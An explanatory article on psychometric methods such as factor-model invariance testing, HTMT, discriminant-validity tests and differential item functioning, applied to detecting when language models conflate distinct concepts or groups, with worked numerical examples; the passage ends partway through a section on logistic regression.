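# Detecting when models conflate distinct concepts with psychometric invariance tests

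## What does it mean for a model to conflate two concepts?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability, anxiety or extraversion, by inferring them from answers to questions. Psychometricians use statistical checks to test whether a set of questions measures what its designers intended, and whether it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Researchers now apply these checks to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can fill in questionnaires, sit exams and grade other people's work. The checks might expose conflation, which occurs when a model fails to separate two concepts, or two groups, that some stated reference separates. For instance, a model that screens job applications might give a high mark for kindness to every applicant it rates as diligent, regardless of what the application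 shows about kindness.

### Constructs, items, respondents and latent variables

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its staff are hardworking and whether they are helpful to colleagues. Each of these traits is a construct. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is meant to measure. An item is one question, statement or task in the test. "I finish my tasks on time" could be an item for hardworking, and "I offer help when a colleague falls behind" could be an item for helpful.

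A respondent is whatever produces one row of answers. A language model can produce rows by answering the items as itself or as a described employee, such as a 45-year-old manager in a manufacturing firm. It can also score performance reviews by rating the employee from 1 to 5 on each construct, so that each review yields one row.

Nobody sees helpfulness itself, only the answers. The statistician therefore posits a latent variable (also called a factor or trait), an unobserved quantity that drives the answers, and infers its value from them. The simplest model is a straight line, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write for personality tests as

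X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on one item and ξ is the latent variable, or factor. The loading λ is the change in expected score for each unit of the factor, the intercept α is the expected score when the factor is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the score. For example, if an item had an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, a respondent of average helpfulness (ξ = 0) would have an expected score of 3, and a respondent one unit above average would have 3.8.

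Two constructs deserve separate names only if their measures give different results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as constructs and applies the usual rule that measures of one construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with measures of a different construct. Evidence that measures of different constructs do differ in this way is called discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a tool for measuring depression, which should not turn out to measure anxiety, because diagnosis and treatment depend on which of them the patient has. Measures of different constructs can still correlate, since depressed people are often anxious, and hardworking people may well be helpful more often than not.

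### Measurement invariance

Discriminant validity concerns two constructs. Measurement invariance concerns one construct and two groups of respondents, and asks whether the test works the same way in both. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the definition that later work on language models has taken over, crediting it to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. A measure is invariant if

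F(x | trait, group) = F(x | trait)

for every answer, trait level and group. F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the bar reads "given". In words: once a researcher knows how helpful a respondent is, learning the respondent's group adds nothing to the prediction of the answers.

The definition allows the groups to differ in average helpfulness, but not in how equally helpful members answer. If the invented item above has an intercept of 3 for managers and 3.5 for everyone else, a manager and a clerk who are equally helpful, both at ξ = 1, have expected scores of 3.8 and 4.3. Anyone comparing their raw answers will wrongly conclude that the clerk is more helpful. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the failure of Meredith's equality at a single item, where respondents from two groups match on the trait but answer differently. For whole questionnaires, researchers usually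 check the equality in stages, starting with the pattern of loadings and moving on to their sizes and the intercepts.

Meredith also required, "to avoid trivialities", that answers still vary among respondents with the same trait level and that trait and group be statistically related. These assumptions matter more for models than they did for people, because a theorist of human testing can set the degenerate cases aside, while anyone who tests a language model has to expect them. A model that answers 4 to every item satisfies the equality perfectly, but its answers measure nothing. A model that ignores the group label, which is one of the things people mean by conflation, also satisfies it, because its answers have the same distribution whichever label the prompt contains.

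### Three meanings of conflation

In the most everyday sense, a model conflates two concepts when its answers or ratings fail to distinguish them. For *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer the same 68 items that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in a real survey. The models answered in the role of those employees, each described by a profile of age, job role, education and similar facts. One questionnaire in the survey has separate scales for task performance, meaning the core duties of the job, and contextual performance, which covers contributions beyond them, such as helping others. The study measured overlap between scales with a common index, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations between scales with correlations within them. On average, 67% of the scale pairs within a questionnaire were too close to count as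 distinct in the models' answers, against 33% in the human answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* offers two hypotheses to explain this. A model may read the profile as one general direction, "hardworking", and answer both scales accordingly, or it may pick 4 for an early positive statement and go on picking 4 for statements with similar wording. Only the first would be a confusion of concepts, and HTMT cannot show which explanation is correct.

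A model can also conflate groups. Researchers test for this by swapping one group label for another and checking whether the output stays the same when it should change. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) cites a version of Anthropic's Claude that described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, although they differed. A model can make this mistake without merging any two traits.

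In the remaining and least visible sense, the answers to an item meant to measure one concept depend partly on another. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance. For example, one question in BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias, describes two people entering a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other manoeuvring a wheelchair, and asks who was unable to understand the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can answer correctly because it is free of prejudice about disability or because it is good at noticing what a text leaves open. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with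 their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This comparison is a fairly weak test, because safety benchmarks that share a concept often agree poorly with each other. The result still matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report when they release a model.

A small extension of the straight-line model shows how this kind of contamination relates to invariance. Let ζ be the unwanted second trait, here skill at careful reading, and γ its loading:

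X = α + λξ + γζ + ε

Among respondents with the same ξ, the expected answers of two groups differ by γ times the difference in their average ζ. If the groups read equally well, that difference is zero and the averages reveal no DIF, however large γ is. Comparing groups therefore reveals the contamination only when they differ in the contaminant. Meredith argued that item bias probably arises from ignored latent variables like ζ.

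Translation is one way to make them differ. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared school mathematics problems in ten languages with their English versions and found significant DIF in 48.3% of the items on average, with a high of 63% in Swahili and Telugu. Perhaps the models' answers in those languages depend on language skill as well as arithmetic. Clumsy translations of particular problems would also produce DIF.

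### Why every claim needs a reference

A model is not necessarily wrong to treat two concepts alike. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the gender in a profile from woman to man, the models' answers moved by only 0.06 of a human standard deviation. Changing the job role between manager and non-manager moved them by 0.49. The human employees showed a similar pattern, with no significant gender difference on any scale and an average difference of 0.46 between managers and non-managers. Compared with these employees, the models were right to respond to role and not to gender. Without the human data, the gender result might look like a failure to distinguish men from women.

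A law can serve as the reference instead of human data. US employment law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so a clothing shop with a no-headwear rule may reject an applicant for wearing a baseball cap but usually not for wearing a hijab. Wang and colleagues built 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups in this way and half of which require treating them alike. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 took equal treatment as correct throughout, so a model that never distinguished between groups could get a perfect score. Some of their own references are value judgements, such as that a white American should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume contest. A user who rejects that judgement has no reason to call it a conflation when a model treats the groups alike, so Wang and colleagues advise users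 to choose the parts of the suite that fit their own values.

Judging whether a model has merged two concepts also requires a reference for comparison. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that grade essays on several qualities at once, looking for halo, the tendency of one general impression to colour every separate mark. The raw overlap between a model's marks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the pooled figure for human graders of one of the essay collections was also high, at 0.64. Students who organise an essay well also tend to write better sentences, and an accurate grader's marks will reflect that. Overlap is therefore evidence of conflation only when it exceeds what the essays warrant, which has to be judged against an independent estimate of how strongly the qualities are related.

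### Finding a difference and finding sameness

A standard statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that a significant result rejects. In tests of invariance and DIF, the null hypothesis is that loadings and intercepts are equal, or that there is no gap between matched groups. This suits someone checking whether an exam is fair, because their concern is that groups differ. With conflation, the concern is that a difference that should exist is missing, so a passed test may be a sign of the problem.

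A non-significant difference does not show that a model treats two concepts as the same. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that conventional p-values can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. Suppose a researcher swaps a group label in 100 profiles and the average answer shifts by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.15. The shift is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the data are consistent both with a model that ignores the label and with one that shifts its answers by a third of a point. Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, conclude that under ordinary testing a researcher can never confidently claim invariance, even when every test is non-significant. They recommend equivalence tests, in which the default hypothesis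 is a difference of at least some stated size.

The human reference data can have the same weakness. The gender difference among the Lithuanian employees was also non-significant, in a sample with about 60 men, and the paper reports that 81% of its demographic comparisons lacked the power to detect a small effect. The human data rule out a large gender gap but not a small one.

Even strong evidence that a model treats two groups the same doesn't show that it conflates them, because the model may distinguish the groups without acting on the distinction. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the half of the Wang suite that concerns values. Each model first had to judge whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and then answer the question. This two-step prompt gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations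 of model and dataset, ahead of direct questioning and of prompts that asked the model to reconsider its answer. The gains suggest that many of the identical answers came from a habit of equal treatment, and that the models could draw the distinction when prompted to. However, the two-step prompt also tells the model that a distinction might be relevant, so it may create some of the awareness it is meant to detect.

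### Who counts as the respondent

All of these statistics depend on variation between rows, and with language models the researcher decides what counts as a row. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether a model resembles an individual or a population from which each prompt draws one member. Their 2026 paper still lists the question as open.

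If each row is a different model, a strong correlation between two constructs means that models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Desai and colleagues found this pattern for capabilities. Model rankings on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well across the two concepts as within each one. This finding describes the benchmarks and the population of models. Larger models with more training may simply do better at everything, even if none of them confuses knowing a fact with drawing an inference.

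Rows can also come from repeated runs of one model. These rows differ only because of random sampling, and they may differ very little. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to models without an assigned character, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at settings that increase randomness.

Researchers can get the missing variation by having the model play a range of described characters, or personas. With personas as rows, a near-perfect correlation between "hardworking" and "helpful to colleagues" is evidence about how that model handles the two concepts, because it means the model portrays no one as diligent and selfish, or lazy and kind. The same holds when a model scores a varied set of real performance reviews. But the result also depends on which personas or reviews are included. If the researcher's descriptions make every diligent character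 kind as well, the correlation is already in the prompts.

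## How do factor models test whether two concepts have merged?

Suppose 500 employees answer three items about being hardworking and three about being helpful to colleagues, and a language model answers the same items while playing 500 employees described to it. A factor model has two factors, one for each trait, and each item has its own intercept α and loading λ in the straight line from before, x = α + λξ + ε. "I finish my tasks on time" loads only on the hardworking factor, "I offer help when a colleague falls behind" loads only on the helpful factor, and the two factors may correlate. Statisticians call this confirmatory factor analysis because the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor. To compare the employees with the language model, the researcher fits the factor model to both groups at once, then constrains more and more of its parameters to be equal across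 the groups.

### The four levels of invariance

Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires both groups to have the same number of factors with the same items on each, but every loading and intercept can differ. If it fails, the items cluster differently in the two groups. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found this with a personality questionnaire, where none of their three language models reproduced the five clusters that human answers form.

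Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal across groups. It fails if, for example, a one-unit increase in the hardworking factor raises the score on "I finish my tasks on time" by 0.8 points among employees but only 0.3 points in the language model's answers. The factor then has no common unit, so a researcher cannot safely compare how strongly it relates to other variables in the two groups.

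Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. It fails for the equally helpful manager and clerk in the earlier example, whose expected answers differ.

Strict invariance also requires ε, the part of the answer that the factor does not explain, to have the same variance in each group. If this fails, one group's answers are noisier. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) reports that scalar invariance is generally considered sufficient in practice. Meredith, however, wanted strict invariance for comparing individuals, because noise affects who passes a selection threshold. Sočan shows that even strict invariance doesn't make individual totals comparable. A total score is a noisy measurement, so the best estimate of someone's trait lies between that score and the group average. Two people with the same total therefore have different expected trait levels if their groups have different averages.

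### How researchers judge fit

Each added constraint makes the factor model fit the data worse or, at best, equally well. The researcher has to decide whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. The usual measure of misfit is a chi-square statistic, which grows with the gap between the averages, variances and covariances in the data and those that the factor model implies. If the added constraints are true, the rise in chi-square from one level to the next follows a known distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the net number of constraints added.

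In the six-item example, metric invariance makes six pairs of loadings equal. It also lets the researcher estimate two factor variances in one of the groups. While the loadings were free, those variances had to be fixed at 1 to give the factors a unit. Six equality constraints minus two newly estimated variances leaves four degrees of freedom, for which the 5% critical value is 9.49. A rise of 15 in chi-square would therefore count against equal loadings.

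The trouble with this test is its dependence on sample size. The same tiny difference in loadings can pass unnoticed with 300 respondents and produce a highly significant result with 30,000. That matters a good deal for language models, which can fill in thousands of questionnaires overnight. Cheung and Rensvold (2002), in *Evaluating goodness-of-fit indexes for testing measurement invariance*, looked for a replacement by simulating two groups and tracking 20 fit indices as they added constraints. One of the three they recommended was the change in the comparative fit index (CFI), which in their simulation depended on neither sample size nor the complexity of the factor model. The index is

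CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_B − df_B)

where M is the factor model, B is a baseline in which the items are unrelated to each other, and df stands for degrees of freedom. Both chi-squares grow with the sample, so their ratio stays fairly stable. By the rule that most researchers took from this work, a constraint fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01.

The two criteria often disagree. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI Among University Students in Peru* (2026) compared students at different types of university in a sample of 820. Constraining the intercepts to be equal worsened the chi-square significantly (p = 0.020) but left the CFI unchanged, and the study accepted scalar invariance. The CFI rule also allows small losses to accumulate. In *Psychometric properties of the German version of the brief resilience scale*, a study of people with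 mental disorders, the CFI fell by 0.003, 0.009 and 0.007 over the three steps from configural to strict invariance. Every step passed, although the CFI fell by 0.019 in total and the chi-square rose from 170 to 358.

There is nothing special about a cutoff of 0.01 for CFI differences. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated non-invariant data and found that a much stricter cutoff of 0.002 performed well. McNeish, in *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, reviews evidence that no single cutoff works across questionnaires, because the spread of CFI differences depends on the factor model and the data. He proposes simulating the researcher's own questionnaire and sample, and taking the cutoff from that simulation. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The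 simulation‑cum‑ROC approach*, warn that fixed cutoffs for fit indices in general are valid only in settings similar to the simulations that produced them. Those simulations imitate human surveys, so a language model whose answers hardly vary, or whose answers to different items all correlate at 0.8, may well fall outside their range.

All of these rules concern changes in fit, so a factor model that fits badly can pass every step as long as its fit doesn't get much worse. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, therefore argues that the configural model must pass a test of its own before anyone compares later levels with it.

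### Partial invariance

When a level of invariance fails, the researcher can look for the items responsible, let their loadings or intercepts differ between groups, and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) used mood ratings from Minnesota and China to show that groups can still be compared on the trait when a few items differ, because the remaining items put both groups on one scale.

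Researchers disagree about how many items must remain invariant. A common rule requires at least two per factor. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* let the intercepts of all but two autonomy support items differ between parents and adolescents, citing a simulation in which comparisons stayed unbiased with up to 80% of items non-invariant. The comparison then depends on those two items, and the researcher has to assume that they work the same way in both groups.

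A questionnaire can pass a test of partial invariance more easily than one of full invariance, but neither test constrains how the two factors relate to each other.

### Why merged concepts can pass every level

The gap is easy to see in the algebra. Give each factor and each item a variance of 1, and let φ be the correlation between the two factors. Then

- two items of the same scale correlate at λ₁λ₂
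- two items of different scales correlate at λ₁λ₂φ

Suppose that every loading is 0.8, both among the employees and in the language model's answers. Items on the same scale then correlate at 0.64 in both groups. If the factor correlation φ is 0.4 among the employees, their items correlate at 0.26 across scales. If φ is 0.98 in the language model's answers, items correlate at 0.63 across scales, almost as strongly as within a scale. The language model portrays almost no diligent people who never help anyone, although there are many among the employees.

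These two groups pass every invariance test from configural to strict, with no loss of fit beyond chance. The loadings are equal, the unexplained variance is 0.36 for every item in both groups, and the intercepts can be equal too. Requiring two factors in each group doesn't change the result, because a two-factor model with φ set to 1 can describe one merged trait perfectly well.

The standard sequence of invariance tests leaves φ free at every level by design. Sočan explains that researchers class equality of factor means, variances and covariances as structural invariance, and interpret a difference in these as a finding about the groups, not as a fault in the measurement. That makes sense for human testing, because if diligence and kindness correlate more strongly in one company than in another, the questionnaire isn't to blame. But someone looking for conflation needs to measure the difference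 in φ.

The sequence is still worth running first because, if the loadings differ, the "helpful" factor in the language model's answers may not be the same as the one in the employees' answers. Comparing the two correlations would then be hard to interpret.

### Testing the factor correlation

The missing step is a test of φ itself. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) compared the available methods by simulation and recommended estimating φ in a confirmatory factor analysis, then checking the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval. If that limit is below 0.8, they see no evidence of a problem. They call the problem marginal from 0.8 to 0.9, moderate from 0.9 to 1, and severe at 1 or above. For example, an estimate of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.03 has an interval from 0.81 to 0.93, so the problem is moderate.

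This rule suits a researcher who wants to show that two scales are distinct, because it flags them as possibly merged until the data exclude a high correlation. The rule can therefore flag two scales simply because the sample is small. In one of Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, with unequal loadings and a true correlation of 0.8, the confidence interval included 1 for 19% of samples with 50 respondents and for none with 1,000.

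To show that a language model has merged two concepts, a researcher needs the lower end of the interval. Suppose the estimated correlation is 0.93 with a standard error of 0.02, so the interval runs from 0.89 to 0.97. The upper end is too high to call the concepts distinct. But the lower end is just under 0.9, so the data don't establish a correlation of at least 0.9 either, although they do establish one above 0.85. An equivalence test works this way, and it requires the researcher to choose the threshold beforehand.

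Many researchers test whether two concepts have merged by comparing a two-factor model with a one-factor model. Rönkkö and Cho examined 73 studies in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* from 2013 to 2016 that assessed discriminant validity, and found that 43 compared their factor model with one that had fewer factors. For six items in a single group, the two-factor model has eight degrees of freedom and the one-factor model has nine. If their chi-squares were 9.1 and 14.0, the difference of 4.9 would exceed the critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, and the researcher would reject the one-factor model.

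That result supports only the very weak claim that the correlation is not exactly 1. With enough rows, the test will reject a single factor even when φ is 0.98, so a language model that almost never separates the two traits will pass as one that distinguishes them. Some researchers have borrowed the CFI rule to avoid this problem, but Rönkkö and Cho prove that, with one constraint, the rule only replaces the critical value of 3.84 with another and still tests the same hypothesis. They propose testing whether φ is 0.9 or more instead. The researcher estimates φ freely and, if the estimate is below 0.9, refits the factor model with φ fixed at 0.9. If the fit is significantly worse, the researcher can reject every correlation of 0.9 or more. The factor variances must be fixed at 1, because otherwise the constraint applies to a covariance and the result depends on the units of the items. Rönkkö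 and Cho found indirect signs that published studies often get this wrong.

Neither procedure compares the model with humans, and a claim of conflation usually needs that comparison. The researcher can constrain φ to be equal in both groups and test the loss of fit, or estimate the difference directly. If φ is 0.46 among employees with a standard error of 0.06, and 0.93 in the language model's answers with a standard error of 0.02, the difference is 0.47 with a standard error of √(0.06² + 0.02²) = 0.063. The 95% interval is about 0.35 to 0.59. This calculation assumes that the two estimates are independent. They are not when each persona copies a real employee, as in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey, so resampling each employee together with the matching persona is better.

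The reference matters because no threshold for φ is well justified by itself. Rönkkö and Cho based theirs on what researchers had tended to accept. In the studies they cite, one team saw a problem when job satisfaction and commitment to the employer correlated at 0.91, while another saw none when the same two constructs correlated at 0.78. Researchers disagreed about correlations between 0.8 and 0.9. Rönkkö and Cho also give cases in which the size of the correlation is misleading. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population but are still different concepts. Conversely, two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it, measure the same quantity, but their readings correlate at about 0.45 because one of them is always stuck at zero.

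### The boundary at a correlation of 1

A perfect correlation is an awkward null hypothesis because it lies at the edge of the possible values. If the true correlation φ is 1, sampling error pushes an unrestricted estimate above 1 about half of the time. Some programs then report an impossible correlation, such as 1.03, with a warning. Others cap the estimate at 1, so in those samples both factor models fit equally well and the chi-square difference is zero.

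The difference is therefore zero half of the time and follows the usual chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom the other half. The usual critical value of 3.84 then gives an error rate of 2.5% instead of the intended 5%, which requires a critical value of 2.71. Rönkkö and Cho's simulations are consistent with this. When the true correlation was 1, their test of a perfect correlation wrongly classified the factors as distinct in roughly 2% to 3% of samples.

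The error makes researchers reject a merger slightly too rarely, and it matters most in small samples. A significant chi-square difference with an estimate of φ above 1 is more likely to mislead, because a careless reader may take the significance as evidence that the concepts are distinct. If the questionnaire has other scales, a perfect correlation also implies that both factors correlate equally with each of them. Merging the factors imposes those equalities, but fixing φ at 1 alone does not, which also often causes software warnings. Testing φ against 0.9 avoids most of these difficulties, because 0.9 is well inside the permitted range.

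### HTMT by hand

A researcher can get a good approximation to φ without fitting a factor model, using only the correlations between items. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between items of different scales by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale:

HTMT = r_between / √(r_within,1 × r_within,2)

If the items within each scale have equal loadings, the algebra above gives a numerator of λ₁λ₂φ and a denominator of λ₁λ₂, so the ratio is φ.

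Take the two scales of three items each, with these invented averages:

| | Employees | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation among hardworking items | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Correlation among helpful items | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Correlation across the two scales | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| HTMT | 0.46 | 0.93 |

For the employees, HTMT is 0.25 / √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.25 / 0.548 = 0.46. For the language model, it is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.72 / 0.775 = 0.93. A usual threshold is 0.85, or more leniently 0.90, so the employees' answers pass and the language model's fail by either standard. In the language model's answers, an item about helping is almost as closely related to the items about working hard as to the other items about helping. The language model's answers are also more consistent within each scale than the employees' answers, which on its own would look like good measurement.

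HTMT entered marketing research in 2015 as a new index, but Rönkkö and Cho prove that it is identical to a much older one, the correlation between total scores corrected for unreliability. Random noise in the answers weakens the correlation between two totals, and dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities corrects for this. The employees' figures show the equivalence. There are nine pairs of items across the scales, so the covariance of the two totals is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. The variances of the totals are 3 + 6 × 0.60 = 6.6 and 3 + 6 × 0.50 = 6.0, so the raw correlation is 2.25 / √(6.6 × 6.0) = 0.36. A scale of k items with average correlation r has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.82 and 0.75 here. The corrected correlation is 0.36 / √(0.82 × 0.75) = 0.46, the same as the HTMT.

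The correction can change the result. Raw totals cannot correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.78 for these employees. The scales would therefore pass the 0.85 threshold on the raw correlation even if the employees' diligence and helpfulness were the same trait.

HTMT assumes that all items in a scale measure their factor equally well, and it can overestimate the correlation between factors when they don't. Rönkkö and Cho simulated scales with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a true correlation of 0.8 between the factors. The average HTMT was 0.88, above the usual threshold, while the factor model's estimate was correct on average. With a true correlation of 1, the average HTMT was 1.10. The factor model is the better choice when the sample allows it, though it also overestimates φ if some items depend on both factors and the model doesn't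 account for this.

### A second method of measurement

Everything so far relies on one questionnaire, so a high φ may reflect the format of the questions rather than the concepts. For instance, a language model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will produce correlations between any two scales whose items are all worded in the same direction.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who coined the term discriminant validity in 1959, thought that no single method could establish it. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways. For the language model, one method could be the questionnaire, and another could be to have each persona write an account of a working week, which human readers would rate for diligence and helpfulness.

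Campbell and Fiske required measurements of the same trait by different methods to correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits, whether by the same method or different ones. They also required the traits to show a similar pattern of correlations under each method. Suppose that diligence scores from the questionnaire and the accounts correlate at only 0.35, while diligence and helpfulness correlate at 0.72 on the questionnaire and at 0.30 in the accounts. These data fail the requirements, and the failure points to the questionnaire as the cause, because the two traits correlate only weakly when the language model writes freely. If they also correlated at 0.72 in the accounts, a merged concept would be a more plausible explanation.

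Despite its name, HTMT needs only one method and cannot make this distinction. Rönkkö and Cho object to the name for that reason, and add that organisational researchers rarely have data from several methods. Such data are much easier to collect from a language model, so there is less excuse for omitting them.

### Comparing loadings and looking for a general factor

Sometimes a researcher doesn't want to assume which items belong together, and lets an exploratory factor analysis find the factors in each group. Tucker's congruence coefficient then measures how similar two factors are. If a and b are the loadings of the same items on a factor in each group, the coefficient is

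Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

It is 1 when the loadings are proportional, and researchers usually take values above about 0.95 to mean that the factors are the same.

Lower congruence values can suggest that a language model has partly reproduced a human factor when it has not. Suppose the employees' hardworking factor has loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 on its own items and 0.1, 0.1 and 0 on the helpful ones, while the language model has one broad factor with a loading of 0.75 on all six. The congruence is 1.80 / √(1.64 × 3.375) = 0.77, even though the broad factor doesn't distinguish the two sets of items. A researcher can detect this with a permutation test, which shuffles the item labels in one group many times and recalculates the coefficient each time to see how often a random arrangement matches or exceeds the real value. Here every shuffle gives the same 0.77 because the broad factor's loadings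 are all equal, so the coefficient contains no information about which items concern hard work.

Congruence can also fail to detect a merger. If the exploratory analysis allows factors to correlate, two groups can have identical loadings, and therefore a congruence of 1, even when the factor correlation φ is 0.4 in one group and 0.98 in the other. The researcher has to report φ as well as congruence.

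A bifactor model measures the overlap more directly. Each item depends on a general factor G, which all the items share, and on a specific factor S for its own scale:

x = α + λ_G G + λ_S S + ε

The general and specific factors are uncorrelated. The general factor's share of the explained variance is the sum of the squared λ_G divided by the sum of all squared loadings (λ_G and λ_S). A share close to 1 means that the scales measure almost nothing beyond the general factor.

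If the general factor affects all six items equally in the worked example, its squared loading must equal the correlation across scales, which is 0.25 for the employees. Subtracting 0.25 from the within-scale correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 gives squared specific loadings of 0.35 and 0.25. The general factor's share is (6 × 0.25) / (3 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.50) = 1.50 / 3.30, or 45%. For the language model it is 4.32 / 4.65, or 93%. These figures are close to HTMT because both calculations divide the correlation across scales by an average of the within-scale correlations. The general factor's share uses the ordinary average, while HTMT uses the geometric one.

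With only two scales, the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal general loadings, so a real analysis generally needs three or more. It also needs a lot of data. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports that the simulations behind the CFI limits for comparing bifactor loadings across groups, about 0.003 to 0.004, used samples of at least 800. A language model can easily supply 800 rows, but the general factor in them may reflect a general impression of the persona, a real connection between the traits, or a preference for the number 4. We can't tell which from the factor's share of the variance, because it is the same in each case.

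## What does differential item functioning reveal about a model?

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis examines one item at a time, whereas the factor models of the previous section compare whole scales. Testing companies routinely use it to find exam questions that may be unfair to some candidates. It compares a reference group, which serves as the baseline, with a focal group, which is the one under study. For language models, the reference group might be human students and the focal group a set of models. The two groups might also be the same models answering in English and in Swahili, or personas described as men and as women.

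The researcher then matches respondents from the two groups on ability and compares how they do on a single item. Ability is latent, so the researcher uses a proxy, usually the total test score. A variant is the rest score, which counts the correct answers on all the other items so that the item under study cannot affect the matching.

### Why the groups have to match

Suppose 200 students and 200 different language models take a science exam. The researcher sorts each group into a lower and a higher ability level by rest score, then looks at one item.

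| | Students correct | Students wrong | Models correct | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Higher ability | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

At both levels, the students do 20 percentage points better than equally able models, so the item shows DIF in the students' favour. The raw totals also favour the students here, with 120 correct answers to the models' 80, but only because each group has 100 members at each level.

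If the success rates stay the same but the models are more able overall, the gap can disappear from the totals. Suppose 150 of the 200 models are at the higher level, but only 50 of the 200 students are. The students give 60 correct answers at the lower level and 40 at the higher one, while the models give 10 and 90. Each group has 100 correct answers, so the item looks neutral even though the models are still 20 percentage points behind the students at each level.

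One can just as easily mistake a gap in overall accuracy for DIF. If 40% of respondents at the lower level and 80% at the higher level answered correctly in both groups, the item would have no DIF, but 70% of these models would get it right, compared with 50% of the students. Psychometricians call this gap, which comes from a real difference in ability, "impact".

Some studies of language models compare items without matching. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language, and subtracted the English answer to each item from the Chinese one. The models tended to score higher in Chinese on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. A model that puts more weight on loyalty when it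 answers in Chinese will shift on every loyalty item, even if each item measures loyalty equally well in both languages. The raw differences can't distinguish this kind of shift from the effect of a few items that work differently in Chinese, and Shao and colleagues state that these differences are not DIF in the conventional sense.

Missing answers make the comparison even harder, because the subtraction works only for items with a usable answer in both languages. The models gave no usable answer to 17% of items in English and 9% in Chinese, even after up to five attempts.

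### Three ways to test an item

The oldest of the common methods needs only a table like the one above. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, took a technique that medical statisticians had developed for comparing groups of patients and applied it to test items. At each ability level, let A and B be the numbers of reference respondents who answer correctly and incorrectly, C and D the same numbers for the focal group, and n the total. The common odds ratio is

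α = Σ(A × D / n) / Σ(B × C / n)

where the sums run over the ability levels. For the students and models in the table, the numerator is 40 × 80 / 200 + 80 × 40 / 200 = 32 and the denominator is 60 × 20 / 200 + 20 × 60 / 200 = 12. The odds ratio is 32 / 12 = 2.67, so a student's odds of answering correctly are 2.67 times those of an equally able model. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts the odds ratio to another scale, D = −2.35 × ln α, and sorts items into three classes. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the rules:

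- Class A (negligible): D is smaller than 1 in absolute size, or not significantly different from zero.
- Class B (intermediate): D is at least 1 and significantly different from zero, but does not meet the conditions for class C.
- Class C (large): D is at least 1.5 in absolute size and significantly greater than 1.

In the example, D is −2.30 with a standard error of 0.54. Its absolute value is 2.4 standard errors above 1, so the item belongs in class C. The negative sign means the item favours the reference group.

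Logistic regression uses the rest score itself, without sorting respondents into levels. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

logit P = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

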